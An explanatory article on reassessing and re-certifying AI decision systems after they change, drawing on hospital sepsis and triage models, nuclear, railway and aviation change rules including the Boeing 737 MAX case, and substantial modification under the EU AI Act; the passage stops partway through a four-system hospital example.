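# Reassessing and re-certifying AI systems after they change

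## What a certificate covers and why a change can undo it

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a particular version of a system meets stated requirements. Regulators and buyers have long wanted such statements about aircraft, medical devices and industrial machines, and they now also want them about AI decision systems, in which a learned model makes, ranks or recommends decisions about people, machines or targets. These systems rarely stay as they were when assessed. Developers retrain them, customers adjust them, users apply them to new tasks, and the conditions that produce their inputs change. Re-certification means assessing the system again, after a change or at the end of a fixed period, and deciding whether the certificate still holds.

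### One hospital, one model

Suppose a company builds a model that ranks patients in a hospital's emergency department by urgency. It scores each patient using their age, vital signs, blood results and the nurse's notes. Anyone above a certain score goes to the top of the queue, unless a nurse overrules the ranking. Before the hospital starts using the model, an outside body tests it on past visits and certifies it.

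That certificate covers one version of the model, with one set of learned numbers and one cut-off score. It also covers only one intended purpose, the use for which the company supplied the system and the outside body assessed it. For example, it might cover ordering the queue for adults but not deciding whom to send home. It also depends on certain conditions, such as a nurse being on duty and a laboratory returning blood results within the hour. The record of version, purpose and conditions is the baseline that anyone checking for changes has to compare against.

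ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the international standards bodies, defines certification in the strict sense as the work of a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. It calls a company's own statement about its product a "declaration". The body that issued a certificate can later suspend it, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it.

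Assurance is a broader idea than certification. It means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. A hospital can have assurance without a certificate, or the reverse. The reasoning is usually set out in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard for such arguments, requires each item of evidence to include its scope, uncertainty and assumptions. In the triage example, the claim might be that at least 95 of every 100 patients who need immediate treatment are placed in the top group, and the evidence might be results on 20,000 visits from the previous two years. The argument then assumes that next year's patients will resemble last year's, that the laboratory will keep reporting in the same units and that nurses will keep checking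 the ranking. None of these assumptions is about the model itself, so the claim can become false even if the software doesn't change.

### Changes in the system, its use and its surroundings

According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, a change in a system's design, use or operating environment can undermine its assurance case. There are real examples of each in hospitals.

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2022 it released a second version that uses a different kind of algorithm. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The main measure was the probability that a model scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, where 0.5 is no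 better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The new version scored higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

Even so, a hospital could not have reused its old evidence unchanged. The score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so each site needed its own cut-off. The new model also came with a restriction that the old one did not have. Epic recommends disregarding the new scores during a patient's first hour until a complete blood count comes back, because scores in that window vary too much. At the University of Michigan, about 30% of sepsis cases fell within that window. A hospital that had argued "every patient has a usable risk score from arrival" could no longer have made that claim after the update, even though the new model was better.

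The way people use a system can change without anyone modifying the system itself. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, concerns software that flags brain scans with a suspected blockage in a large artery. The software's only purpose is to move urgent scans up the reading queue. A doctor still reads every scan, so when the software misses a blockage, the patient is diagnosed later but still diagnosed. Reports from practice suggested that some providers did not know this. If a doctor treats an unflagged scan as an all-clear, or relies on the software for arteries it was not tested on, a miss can lead to injury or death, even if the software's error rate has not changed.

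The older Epic model is again the best example of a change in surroundings. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived, with the alert threshold at 6 throughout. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and their remaining patients were sicker on average. Even so, the total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so an assurance case that assumed nurses could answer every alert might have failed on workload alone.

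Most shifts are slower. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Among 100 typical patients from 2017–2019, 11 of whom have sepsis, the model would miss one more sepsis case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008–2010. Changes in staff habits can also shift a model's inputs. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes anaesthetists who began recording a standard rating of patients' fitness for surgery more often when the pandemic started. They kept doing so after the mix of patients had nearly returned to normal, so part of the shift in the data came from changed record-keeping.

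### Where inside the system a change can happen

The model is only one layer of an AI decision system, and a change at any layer can alter what happens to a patient. The table illustrates each layer with the triage example. In this version of the example, the hospital also uses a language model to summarise the nurses' notes.

| Layer | What it is | A change in the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past cases from which the model learned | The company adds records from a children's hospital |
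| Weights | Learned numbers that turn inputs into a score | The company retrains the model overnight |
| Prompts | Standing written instructions to a language model | An engineer rewords the instruction for summarising notes |
| Connected tools | Databases and programs that feed the model or act for it | The laboratory system switches to new units |
| Filters | Rules that block or alter inputs and outputs | The hospital hides repeat warnings for eight hours |
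| Thresholds | Scores at which the system acts | A manager lowers the cut-off for a busy winter |
| Human oversight | People who check and can overrule | The night shift loses the nurse who reviewed the ranking |

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, give a similar list for the EU's AI Act. It includes changes that few engineers would call updates, such as a new explanation screen or a revised procedure for stopping the system. For robots, the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists recalibrated sensors, different tools and heavier loads among the changes that can invalidate a claim about a robot without causing any obvious failure.

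Different people control these layers and may not talk to one another. The company retrains the model, the hospital sets the threshold, and whoever cuts the night shift may not know that the nurse was part of a safety argument.

### Why learned models are harder to reassess

Programmers divide ordinary software into modules with limited connections between them. If someone rewrites the routine that prints patients' wristbands, automatic tools can list every part of the program that depends on it. The team retests those parts and leaves the rest alone with reasonable confidence.

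*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, explains why this breaks down for learned models. It calls the problem entanglement, and it is the origin of a slogan that people in the field still repeat, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input based on all the others, so the weights depend on one another.

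Two of the triage model's inputs are a blood test and the nurse's rating of how ill the patient looks. Both track the severity of the illness, so the model learns to rely partly on each. If the hospital hires many new nurses whose ratings are less consistent, and the company retrains the model, it will tend to rely less on the rating and more on the blood test. Patients with unusual blood results will then get different scores, even though the blood test hasn't changed. Sculley and colleagues say the same applies to changes in the training settings, the choice of data and "essentially every other possible tweak".

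A repair can do damage in the same way. Suppose the department's thermometers have always read half a degree low, and the model was trained on those readings. If a technician recalibrates the thermometers, the model's scores will be off even though the temperatures are now correct. Retraining can also invalidate a threshold that a person set by hand. A cut-off of 70 that used to pick out the sickest tenth of patients may pick out the sickest fifth after retraining.

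One remedy is to split the task among several separate models and combine their answers. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one of these models can make the combined system less accurate. Such combinations often work because the models make different mistakes, and the improved model's remaining mistakes may now coincide with the others'.

The slogan is an overstatement. The paper draws on engineering experience and doesn't measure how far a typical change spreads, and many updates must leave most outputs almost unchanged. Ordinary code can also behave unexpectedly. The same paper notes that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code left in its system. But even a weaker version of the claim creates a problem for certifiers, because nobody can tell from the description of a change which of a learned model's outputs it has left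 alone. Somebody has to test the new version, and average results aren't enough, since a retrained triage model can be more accurate overall but worse for patients over eighty. For this reason, Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring results separately for different slices of the data.

### Whether it is still the same system

When a company replaces every weight in a model, it is unclear whether the result is still the model that the outside body certified. The problem resembles the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace it plank by plank. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the puzzle has practical consequences for AI, and illustrates them with an imagined hospital triage system. When a respiratory disease hits older patients hard, the provider repeatedly retrains the model overnight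 for about a month, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee. The system's accuracy holds steady, and twelve institutions have bought licences. The provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree.

Ferrario answers by looking at function rather than parts. A system persists if it keeps the same intended function, the same list of requirements for working properly, and the same level of performance against that list. A company could replace every weight and still have the same system. The triage system in his story probably fails the test, because the fairness constraints and the explanations altered what counts as working properly, unless the provider had planned for them from the start. (The AI Act has its own legal test, "substantial modification", which also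 turns on whether the provider foresaw the change.)

Because Ferrario's approach makes the level of performance part of a system's identity, a system that nobody has touched can stop being "the same" when its patients change. That is hard to accept as metaphysics, since a car with worn brakes is still the same car, but it makes good sense as a rule for certificates, because the inspector's verdict on the brakes no longer holds. Ferrario's way of measuring the level is a more serious worry. He favours a single composite grade in coarse steps, so that a temporary dip in one quality need not matter if the others stay high. This avoids reassessment over trivial changes, but it could also let better explanations make up for more missed emergencies. Which of these happens depends on how the qualities are weighted, and he accepts that there is no universal way to choose the weights.

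The same question arises with the twelve licences, because the copies may not count as one system. Staff at all four health systems in the Epic study tuned the new model on local patient data before switching it on. One product name therefore covered at least four different models, and a test result from one hospital was weak evidence about the model at another.

### How often to reassess

If nobody reassesses a changed system, the certificate becomes false and people go on trusting it. A full reassessment after every change would prevent this, but a fix for a known fault would then have to wait for approval while the faulty version stays in use. Ferrario points out that reassessment is expensive and disrupts operations, and that vague rules give competing companies room to avoid it. The expense also gives providers a reason to describe a change as minor, or not to make it at all.

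Leaving a system unchanged also carries risks. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that a ban on updates would leave a system less suited to the world as it changes, though they also argue that notifying users of every update would overwhelm them. In August 2025, three years after the second version of the Epic model came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the first, which had ranked patients less accurately at every site in the comparison. Their reasons are not known and may have nothing to do with reassessment, but a slow approval process would also leave patients being assessed by an older, less accurate version.

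Assessment can also be too slow. If a provider retrains the system every night, as in Ferrario's story, the results of a two-week assessment apply to a version that is fourteen updates old.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes tying each change in a robot to the particular claims, assumptions and tests it affects, rather than requiring complete recertification after every observation. A small change would then call for a few regression tests, which check whether something that worked before still works, while a change to the robot's core behaviour or physical capabilities might call for a new evaluation of the whole system. This is sensible, and probably the only practical way to keep a certificate accurate. However, it depends on somebody knowing which claims a change affects, and this is hard to determine with an entangled model.

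## How older safety industries separate minor changes from major ones

Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft manufacturers constantly change approved systems, and no regulator could reassess everything each time. Each industry therefore has a change trigger, a rule stating which changes require reassessment. Medical-device regulators and the drafters of the EU's AI Act later faced the same problem, but the older rules have a longer track record, including a notorious failure with the Boeing 737 MAX.

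### Nuclear power: eight criteria

A US nuclear plant's baseline is its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accident calculations behind its licence. Changes to any of these are governed by 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, available in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The plant's operator can make a change without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence amendment if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria.

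Four of the criteria concern harm that the safety report has already analysed. The operator needs an amendment if the change would more than minimally increase how often a known accident happens, how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two more criteria apply if the change could cause a type of accident that nobody has analysed or a malfunction with a new result. Under another, the operator needs approval to exceed or alter the design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

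The remaining criterion covers the method of evaluation. An operator can switch to a new safety calculation only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose, and can adjust the old one only if the results stay essentially the same or err on the side of caution. Without these limits, an operator whose new pump failed the old calculation might be tempted to switch to one that the pump passed. AI companies face a similar temptation. If a company replaces its test set at the same time as its model, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from the model or the test.

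A change that meets any one criterion needs an amendment, even if it brings a benefit elsewhere. For example, a new control system that halves the frequency of one type of accident but makes another type possible still needs an amendment. Under Ferrario's composite grade, the improvement could offset the new risk.

The rule also covers procedures, including the operator actions and response times that the safety report assumes. A slower alarm can therefore count as a change to the plant even if the machinery stays the same, but only if someone wrote down the assumed response time.

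Another weakness is that the baseline moves. The rule treats the safety report as already including any changes the operator has evaluated since the last update, so the operator compares each new change with the plant as it now stands. As written, the rule could allow a series of minimal increases to add up to a large one without requiring approval, unless it reached one of the fixed limits.

### Railways: six criteria and a judgement

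The EU's railway rule, European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), covers technical, operational and organisational changes, so a reorganisation of maintenance staff can count as well as new signalling. The "proposer", usually the train operator, track manager or manufacturer making the change, first decides whether it affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer decides whether the change is significant, using six criteria:

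- **Failure consequence:** the worst credible outcome if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
- **Novelty:** how new the change is to the railway sector and to the organisation making it.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether staff can watch the changed system throughout its life and step in.
- **Reversibility:** whether the organisation can go back to the old system.
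- **Additionality:** whether the change is significant when combined with recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant.

The regulation gives no scores or weights and leaves the decision to expert judgement. If the change is significant, the proposer must follow a formal risk process and have an independent assessment body check it. Otherwise, a written justification is enough. The UK's Safety and Reliability Society stresses in webinar answers (SaRS, 2021) that a proposer must still control the risks of a change that is not significant, so the classification mainly affects whether somebody independent checks the work.

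Novelty and complexity affect how likely the proposer is to have misjudged the change, and monitoring and reversibility affect how easily the proposer could notice a mistake and recover from it. None of the four is a good measure of how bad a failure would be.

Additionality addresses the problem of the moving baseline by assessing changes together. Under the regulation's predecessor (European Commission, 2009), the proposer should consider every safety-related change to the same part of the system since the last full risk assessment, or since the rule took effect if that was later, and judge whether "the totality of such changes" is significant.

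Suppose the triage model from the previous section places 97 of every 100 urgent patients in the top group when the outside body certifies it, and the certificate requires at least 95. The company then makes five updates, each of which lowers that number by 0.5. Each drop looks trivial when the company compares the new version only with the one before it, but after the fifth update the number is 94.5, below what the certificate requires.

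To apply additionality, the proposer needs a record of every change, including those it approved without a full assessment. It also needs a way to add the changes up, which is easy for lost patients but not for a new explanation screen plus a new cut-off score. With a learned model, it would be safer to test the newest version directly against the last fully assessed version, since the effects of separate updates may not simply add.

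### Aviation: how much approval, and under which rules

An aircraft manufacturer holds a type certificate, which approves a design rather than an individual aircraft. When the manufacturer changes the design, eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* separately governs how much approval the change needs and which edition of the safety rules the changed aircraft must meet. The edition matters because a design can stay in production for fifty years while regulators keep tightening the rules.

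In aviation, the first question is whether a change is minor or major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. All other changes are major. A manufacturer can approve a minor change itself, using a method that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts, and send in the supporting data afterwards. For a major change, it must first give the FAA the data and show that the change complies with the rules.

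On the second question, the default is that the change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. However, the manufacturer can use older rules, as old as those in its existing certificate, if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. It can also do so for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its certification.

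The FAA's guidance *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) gives pressurising an unpressurised fuselage as an example of a significant change. If a change is so extensive that most of the old evidence no longer applies, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

The guidance also adds successive changes together. If a manufacturer proposes a 5% increase in weight after earlier increases of 4% and 3%, it must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12%. The total resets when the manufacturer brings the affected area up to newer rules.

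In 2012, the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* narrowed the wording of this requirement. The 2000 version had required manufacturers to show that the "changed product" complied. The amendment limited this to the change and the areas it affected, which the agency said it had always intended.

### One software update under all three rules

Suppose a company sells a machine-learning model that monitors vibrations in rotating machinery and warns staff when a bearing is about to fail. A nuclear plant uses it on a cooling pump, a railway uses it on train axles and an aircraft manufacturer uses it on engines. The company retrains the model, and the new version catches more failing bearings but takes 8 seconds to raise the alarm instead of 6. The version that the original assessors tested took 2 seconds, and two earlier updates each added 2 more.

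Suppose the nuclear plant's safety report assumes that operators get the warning within 7 seconds, in time to stop the pump before it seizes, and nobody has analysed what happens if it does seize. The update makes a malfunction with a new result possible, so the plant needs an amendment before making the change, however much better the model has become at detecting faults. The two earlier updates would not have needed an amendment. This one might not need one either if the safety report didn't mention the warning's timing.

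On the railway, the worst case is a derailment, though detectors beside the track might catch an overheating axle that the model misses. Staff already know the software, can compare its warnings with what the workshop finds, and can reinstall the old version overnight. On its own, the update would probably not be significant. But additionality requires the proposer to consider the whole rise from 2 seconds to 8, and two competent experts could then disagree about whether the change is significant.

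The aircraft manufacturer would probably have to call the update major, because a slower engine warning affects how the aircraft operates. But if it thought 2 seconds was too little to be "appreciable", it could call the update minor and send the FAA the data later. Either way, the update would almost certainly not be "significant", since under its guidance the FAA judges significance at the level of the whole aircraft. The manufacturer could therefore use the rules on warnings that applied when the aircraft was first certified, even if regulators had since made them stricter.

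### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending a certificate from 1967. The aircraft had new engines, and without software it might not have met the handling rules. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

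On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The crashes killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). The German broadcaster DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the planes' noses down because of readings from a single faulty sensor.

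The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most detailed official study of how the change assessment went wrong. The review panel came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing originally designed MCAS to improve handling in certain high-speed turns. During the flight programme, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall, and extended MCAS to low speeds. The panel's chair described this as a shift from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Yet Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version.

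The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff on it. But the description was scattered across many documents, mostly revisions of paperwork for the previous 737, and the panel concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from them which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, without the detailed analysis and its assumptions, and the summary came too late to influence the design. MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that judged what training pilots needed did not fully know about it either.

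One of Boeing's hidden assumptions was that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over 1 degree in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a malfunction is coming. The panel found no studies that supported the figure, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer response times.

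Better paperwork might have exposed all this, but it would not have fixed the rule, which covered only "the change and areas affected by the change". The sensor that fed MCAS was the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected it, so it fell outside the rule even though MCAS now relied on it to decide when to push the nose down. Members of the panel recommended that assessors also examine areas *affecting* a change. The same gap could easily appear in AI. If a hospital starts letting its triage model send patients home automatically, the thermometer is unchanged, but a faulty reading that a nurse would once have noticed can now lead the model to discharge a sick patient.

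The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new certificate and which edition of the safety rules applied to it. It judged the process effective for assessing separate changes but inadequate for assessing cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and human factors. Boeing had presented separate evidence of compliance for each change and had done much of the risk analysis at the subsystem level. The FAA's guidance on which changes require a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat software changes as possible grounds for one.

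The panel's members wanted assessors to assume the opposite, that a change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew, until somebody shows otherwise. Taken literally, this would make every small improvement expensive, and the members did say that the depth of assessment should depend on a change's impact. Somebody would therefore still have to judge the impact in advance. But the manufacturer would have to show that an area was unaffected, and could no longer leave it out just because nobody had thought of it.

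Congress later required manufacturers to tell the FAA about changes that materially alter safety-critical information. That information includes the operation and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA's draft policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, would bar manufacturers from classifying such a change as minor, though they would still do the classifying.

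### Who classifies, by what measure, and who checks

The three rules differ on several choices that any trigger for AI systems also has to make.

| | Nuclear (US) | Railways (EU) | Aviation (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change | Operator | Proposer | Manufacturer, though the FAA decides what is "significant" |
| What the test measures | Effects on known and new accidents, limits and methods | Worst case, uncertainty and recent history | Effect on airworthiness, then extent of the change to the whole aircraft |
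| Earlier small changes | Become part of the baseline | Count towards significance | Count until newer rules apply |
| How the regulator learns of minor changes | Report at least every 24 months | Supervision and annual reports | Data sent after approval |

All three let the organisation that wants the change make the first judgement, partly because it knows the system best and partly because regulators lack the staff. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. An AI regulator would be similarly short of staff when overseeing any large company.

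An organisation that judges its own changes has a reason to understate them, because calling a change significant brings delay and outside scrutiny. The panel found signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing engineers who did this work. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but then handed them to Boeing's unit. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, although nobody can test that.

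One alternative is to stop letting the proposer decide whether a change is minor. According to *CSM (Common Safety Method)*, by the Czech rail authority Drážní úřad, the EU's rail agency is doing this for trains, so every change to them will need an independent assessment. This removes the incentive to call a change minor, but it also means paying for an assessor even when the change is minor.

The choice of measure matters even more for learned models. Under the FAA's guidance, significance "is determined by the magnitude of the type design change". Magnitude is a reasonable guide for a change such as a longer fuselage, but a poor one for software, where an engineer can give a program far more authority by editing a few lines. It is an even worse guide for an entangled model. The nuclear criteria use consequences instead, but they require the operator to predict those consequences, which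 is hard with a learned model. The railway criteria fit best, because a company can usually tell whether it could detect and undo a bad update, even when it can't predict what the update will do.

Most checks on the classification come later. The nuclear operator must write down why each change did not need an amendment, and the railway regulation requires operators and track managers to audit themselves and to summarise their decisions on significance every year. The national rail authority supervises this, but when it approves new trains and equipment, it can demand extra checks only if it can show a substantial safety risk. There is little evidence on how well the system works. In its *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (2022), the European Union Agency for Railways said that many organisations had not yet used the method for long enough to "learn by doing".

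An auditor who reviews only the changes classified as significant will miss the errors that matter most, which are significant changes wrongly classified as minor. An AI regulator would need to sample the minor changes too, and much more often than the NRC's rule requires. A company that retrains its model every night and reports every 24 months would put about 730 versions into use between reports.

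## Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. It does not cover purely military systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", it needs a new assessment.

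### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(23) defines substantial modification, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, breaks the definition into three conditions. A change is a substantial modification if it is made after the system's release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose covered by the assessment.

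It isn't always clear when a changed version has been released. Suppose a company tests a new version of its ranking model on 5% of real job applications. CERRE notes that this trial could count either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Separate rules allow such tests for high-risk systems, but require a test plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved.

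The word "initial" fixes the baseline at the first assessment, so a provider has to judge each later change against what it foresaw then. A US nuclear operator's baseline, by contrast, moves with every change.

A change might affect compliance with the requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. CERRE's examples include changes that make a system meet a requirement "to a different degree", so a retrained triage model might count as substantially modified even if it had become more accurate. The preamble is broader still. According to *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, and a new operating system is one of the examples. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws but are not binding.

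A change of purpose counts as a substantial modification even if the software stays the same. For example, a hospital changes the purpose of its triage model if it starts using it to decide whom to send home. The definition requires a change to the system or its purpose, so it excludes changes in the surroundings, such as the effect of COVID-19 on the Epic sepsis alerts. The Act leaves those to the provider's monitoring after release.

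### A new system, and perhaps a new provider

Under Recital 128, a substantially modified AI system counts as a new one. The binding rule is in Article 43(4), which requires the modified system to go through a new conformity assessment even if the organisation already using it keeps using it.

Under Article 25, a customer or other outside party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its legal provider if the system remains high-risk. That party then takes on the duties of a manufacturer, including the conformity assessment.

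The same happens if someone gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general chat assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it that ranks CVs against a job description. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without any technical change to the assistant. The outcome is less clear if a company gives the assistant to all its staff and some people in HR start using it to compare candidates. CERRE points out that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers, even though the law is meant to concentrate on the riskiest systems.

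A new provider may know little about how the system was built, so the EU amended Article 25 in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended text (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. Where needed, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can now be fined for failing to do so.

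The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This seems to help the maker of a chat assistant but not the vendor of a hiring tool, which is already high-risk. According to CERRE, the Act also doesn't appear to require the party making the change to tell the original provider, so the vendor may still believe that its customer is using the version it assessed.

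### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The idea of substantial modification comes from EU product law. The Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide", a non-binding handbook on that law, gives three criteria for when a modified product counts as new. As CERRE sets them out, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. Someone must also supply the modified product to others or, where the relevant law covers this, put it into service.

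The Blue Guide's test is narrower than the AI Act's because all three conditions must hold. A change that only made a machine safer would not create a new product under the Blue Guide. Under the AI Act, read literally, an unforeseen improvement in accuracy could require a new assessment, and so could a new purpose that is no more dangerous than the old one. A regulator might still read the risk condition into the Act, since Recital 128 describes the Act's approach as "in line with" the established notion of substantial modification for products. That would be sensible, because otherwise providers would have a reason to delay improvements.

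Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer also need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects of the product that the modification doesn't affect. Suppose a vendor adds video analysis to a hiring tool. Its tests of how the tool stores records are probably still valid, but its tests of ranking accuracy aren't if the video now contributes to the ranking. Retraining the model is harder to deal with, because changing one part of a learned model can change how the rest behaves. The record-keeping tests are still valid, but the vendor can't assume that any of the old accuracy results are.

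The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, defines substantial modification very similarly. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with that Act's essential requirements or modifies the intended purpose that was assessed. In the Commission's draft guidance, which CERRE summarises, the test for a software update is whether it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. A manufacturer has to consider whether the update gives attackers a new way in, makes a new kind of attack possible, or alters how likely or how damaging a known risk is. A patch that only closes a security hole would then be routine, while an update that lets people control a camera over the internet for the first time might be substantial.

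The European Commission has issued its guidance for manufacturers, as announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, so they should use that text instead of the draft. CERRE suggests that the AI Act could borrow the method but not the thresholds, since the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with security. The method also suits security better than problems such as unfairness. Engineers usually know when they have added a way into a system, but retraining can make a model less fair to older applicants without anyone adding a feature.

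### A retailer's hiring tool

CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that buys a high-risk AI system to screen job applications. The system has passed a conformity assessment for ranking candidates against a defined profile for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records that were not used to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and makes recommendations about their fit for the job.

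If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification on both grounds. The Act lists promotion separately from recruitment, so the intended purpose has changed. The new data and the video feature may also alter accuracy and bias, which affects compliance. The retailer made the changes, so it would become the provider.

CERRE then gives four variants, each with only one change, and leaves the answers largely open. They turn on different clauses.

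**More jobs.** The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, with no new data or features. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on the purpose clause in Article 3(23), which refers to the purpose *for which the system has been assessed*. The vendor had the tool assessed for entry-level shop jobs. Ranking accountants against a profile for shop assistants is hard to fit within that purpose, so the change is probably substantial, even though recruitment is still the listed use. CERRE says guidance is needed on expansions within a single use. If the vendor had obtained an assessment for all retail jobs, the change would not be substantial.

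**Routine retraining.** The HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends first on whether the vendor foresaw the retraining. Suppose the tool previously shortlisted men and women at the same rate, and now shortlists 30% of men and 26% of women. If the vendor's assessment planned for yearly retraining and showed that the system would still comply with a gap of up to 5 percentage points, the update is not substantial. If the assessment allowed only 2 points, or didn't mention retraining, the compliance clause applies, and the 4-point gap could well make the update substantial.

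**New settings.** The HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's controls. The vendor must have expected people to use these controls, which suggests that it foresaw the change. However, it may have assessed only some of the settings. If it tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 and the retailer picks 35, the better view is that the change was unforeseen, and whether it counts as a substantial modification then depends on the compliance clause. The retailer could therefore become a provider in law because an HR manager changed a setting, even if nobody touched the code or the training data.

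**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so the compliance clause makes this a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for the replacement in its initial assessment. The vendor remains the provider, and the retailer may have had no say in the change.

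### A hospital with four connected systems

CERRE's other main example is harder, because the clauses give a clear answer and the answer looks wrong. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- **System B** suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
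- **System C** watches patients on the ward afterwards. It raises the alarm sooner for those whom A rated as high-risk, and later for the others to avoid tiring the staff with false alarms.
- **System D** helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's output.

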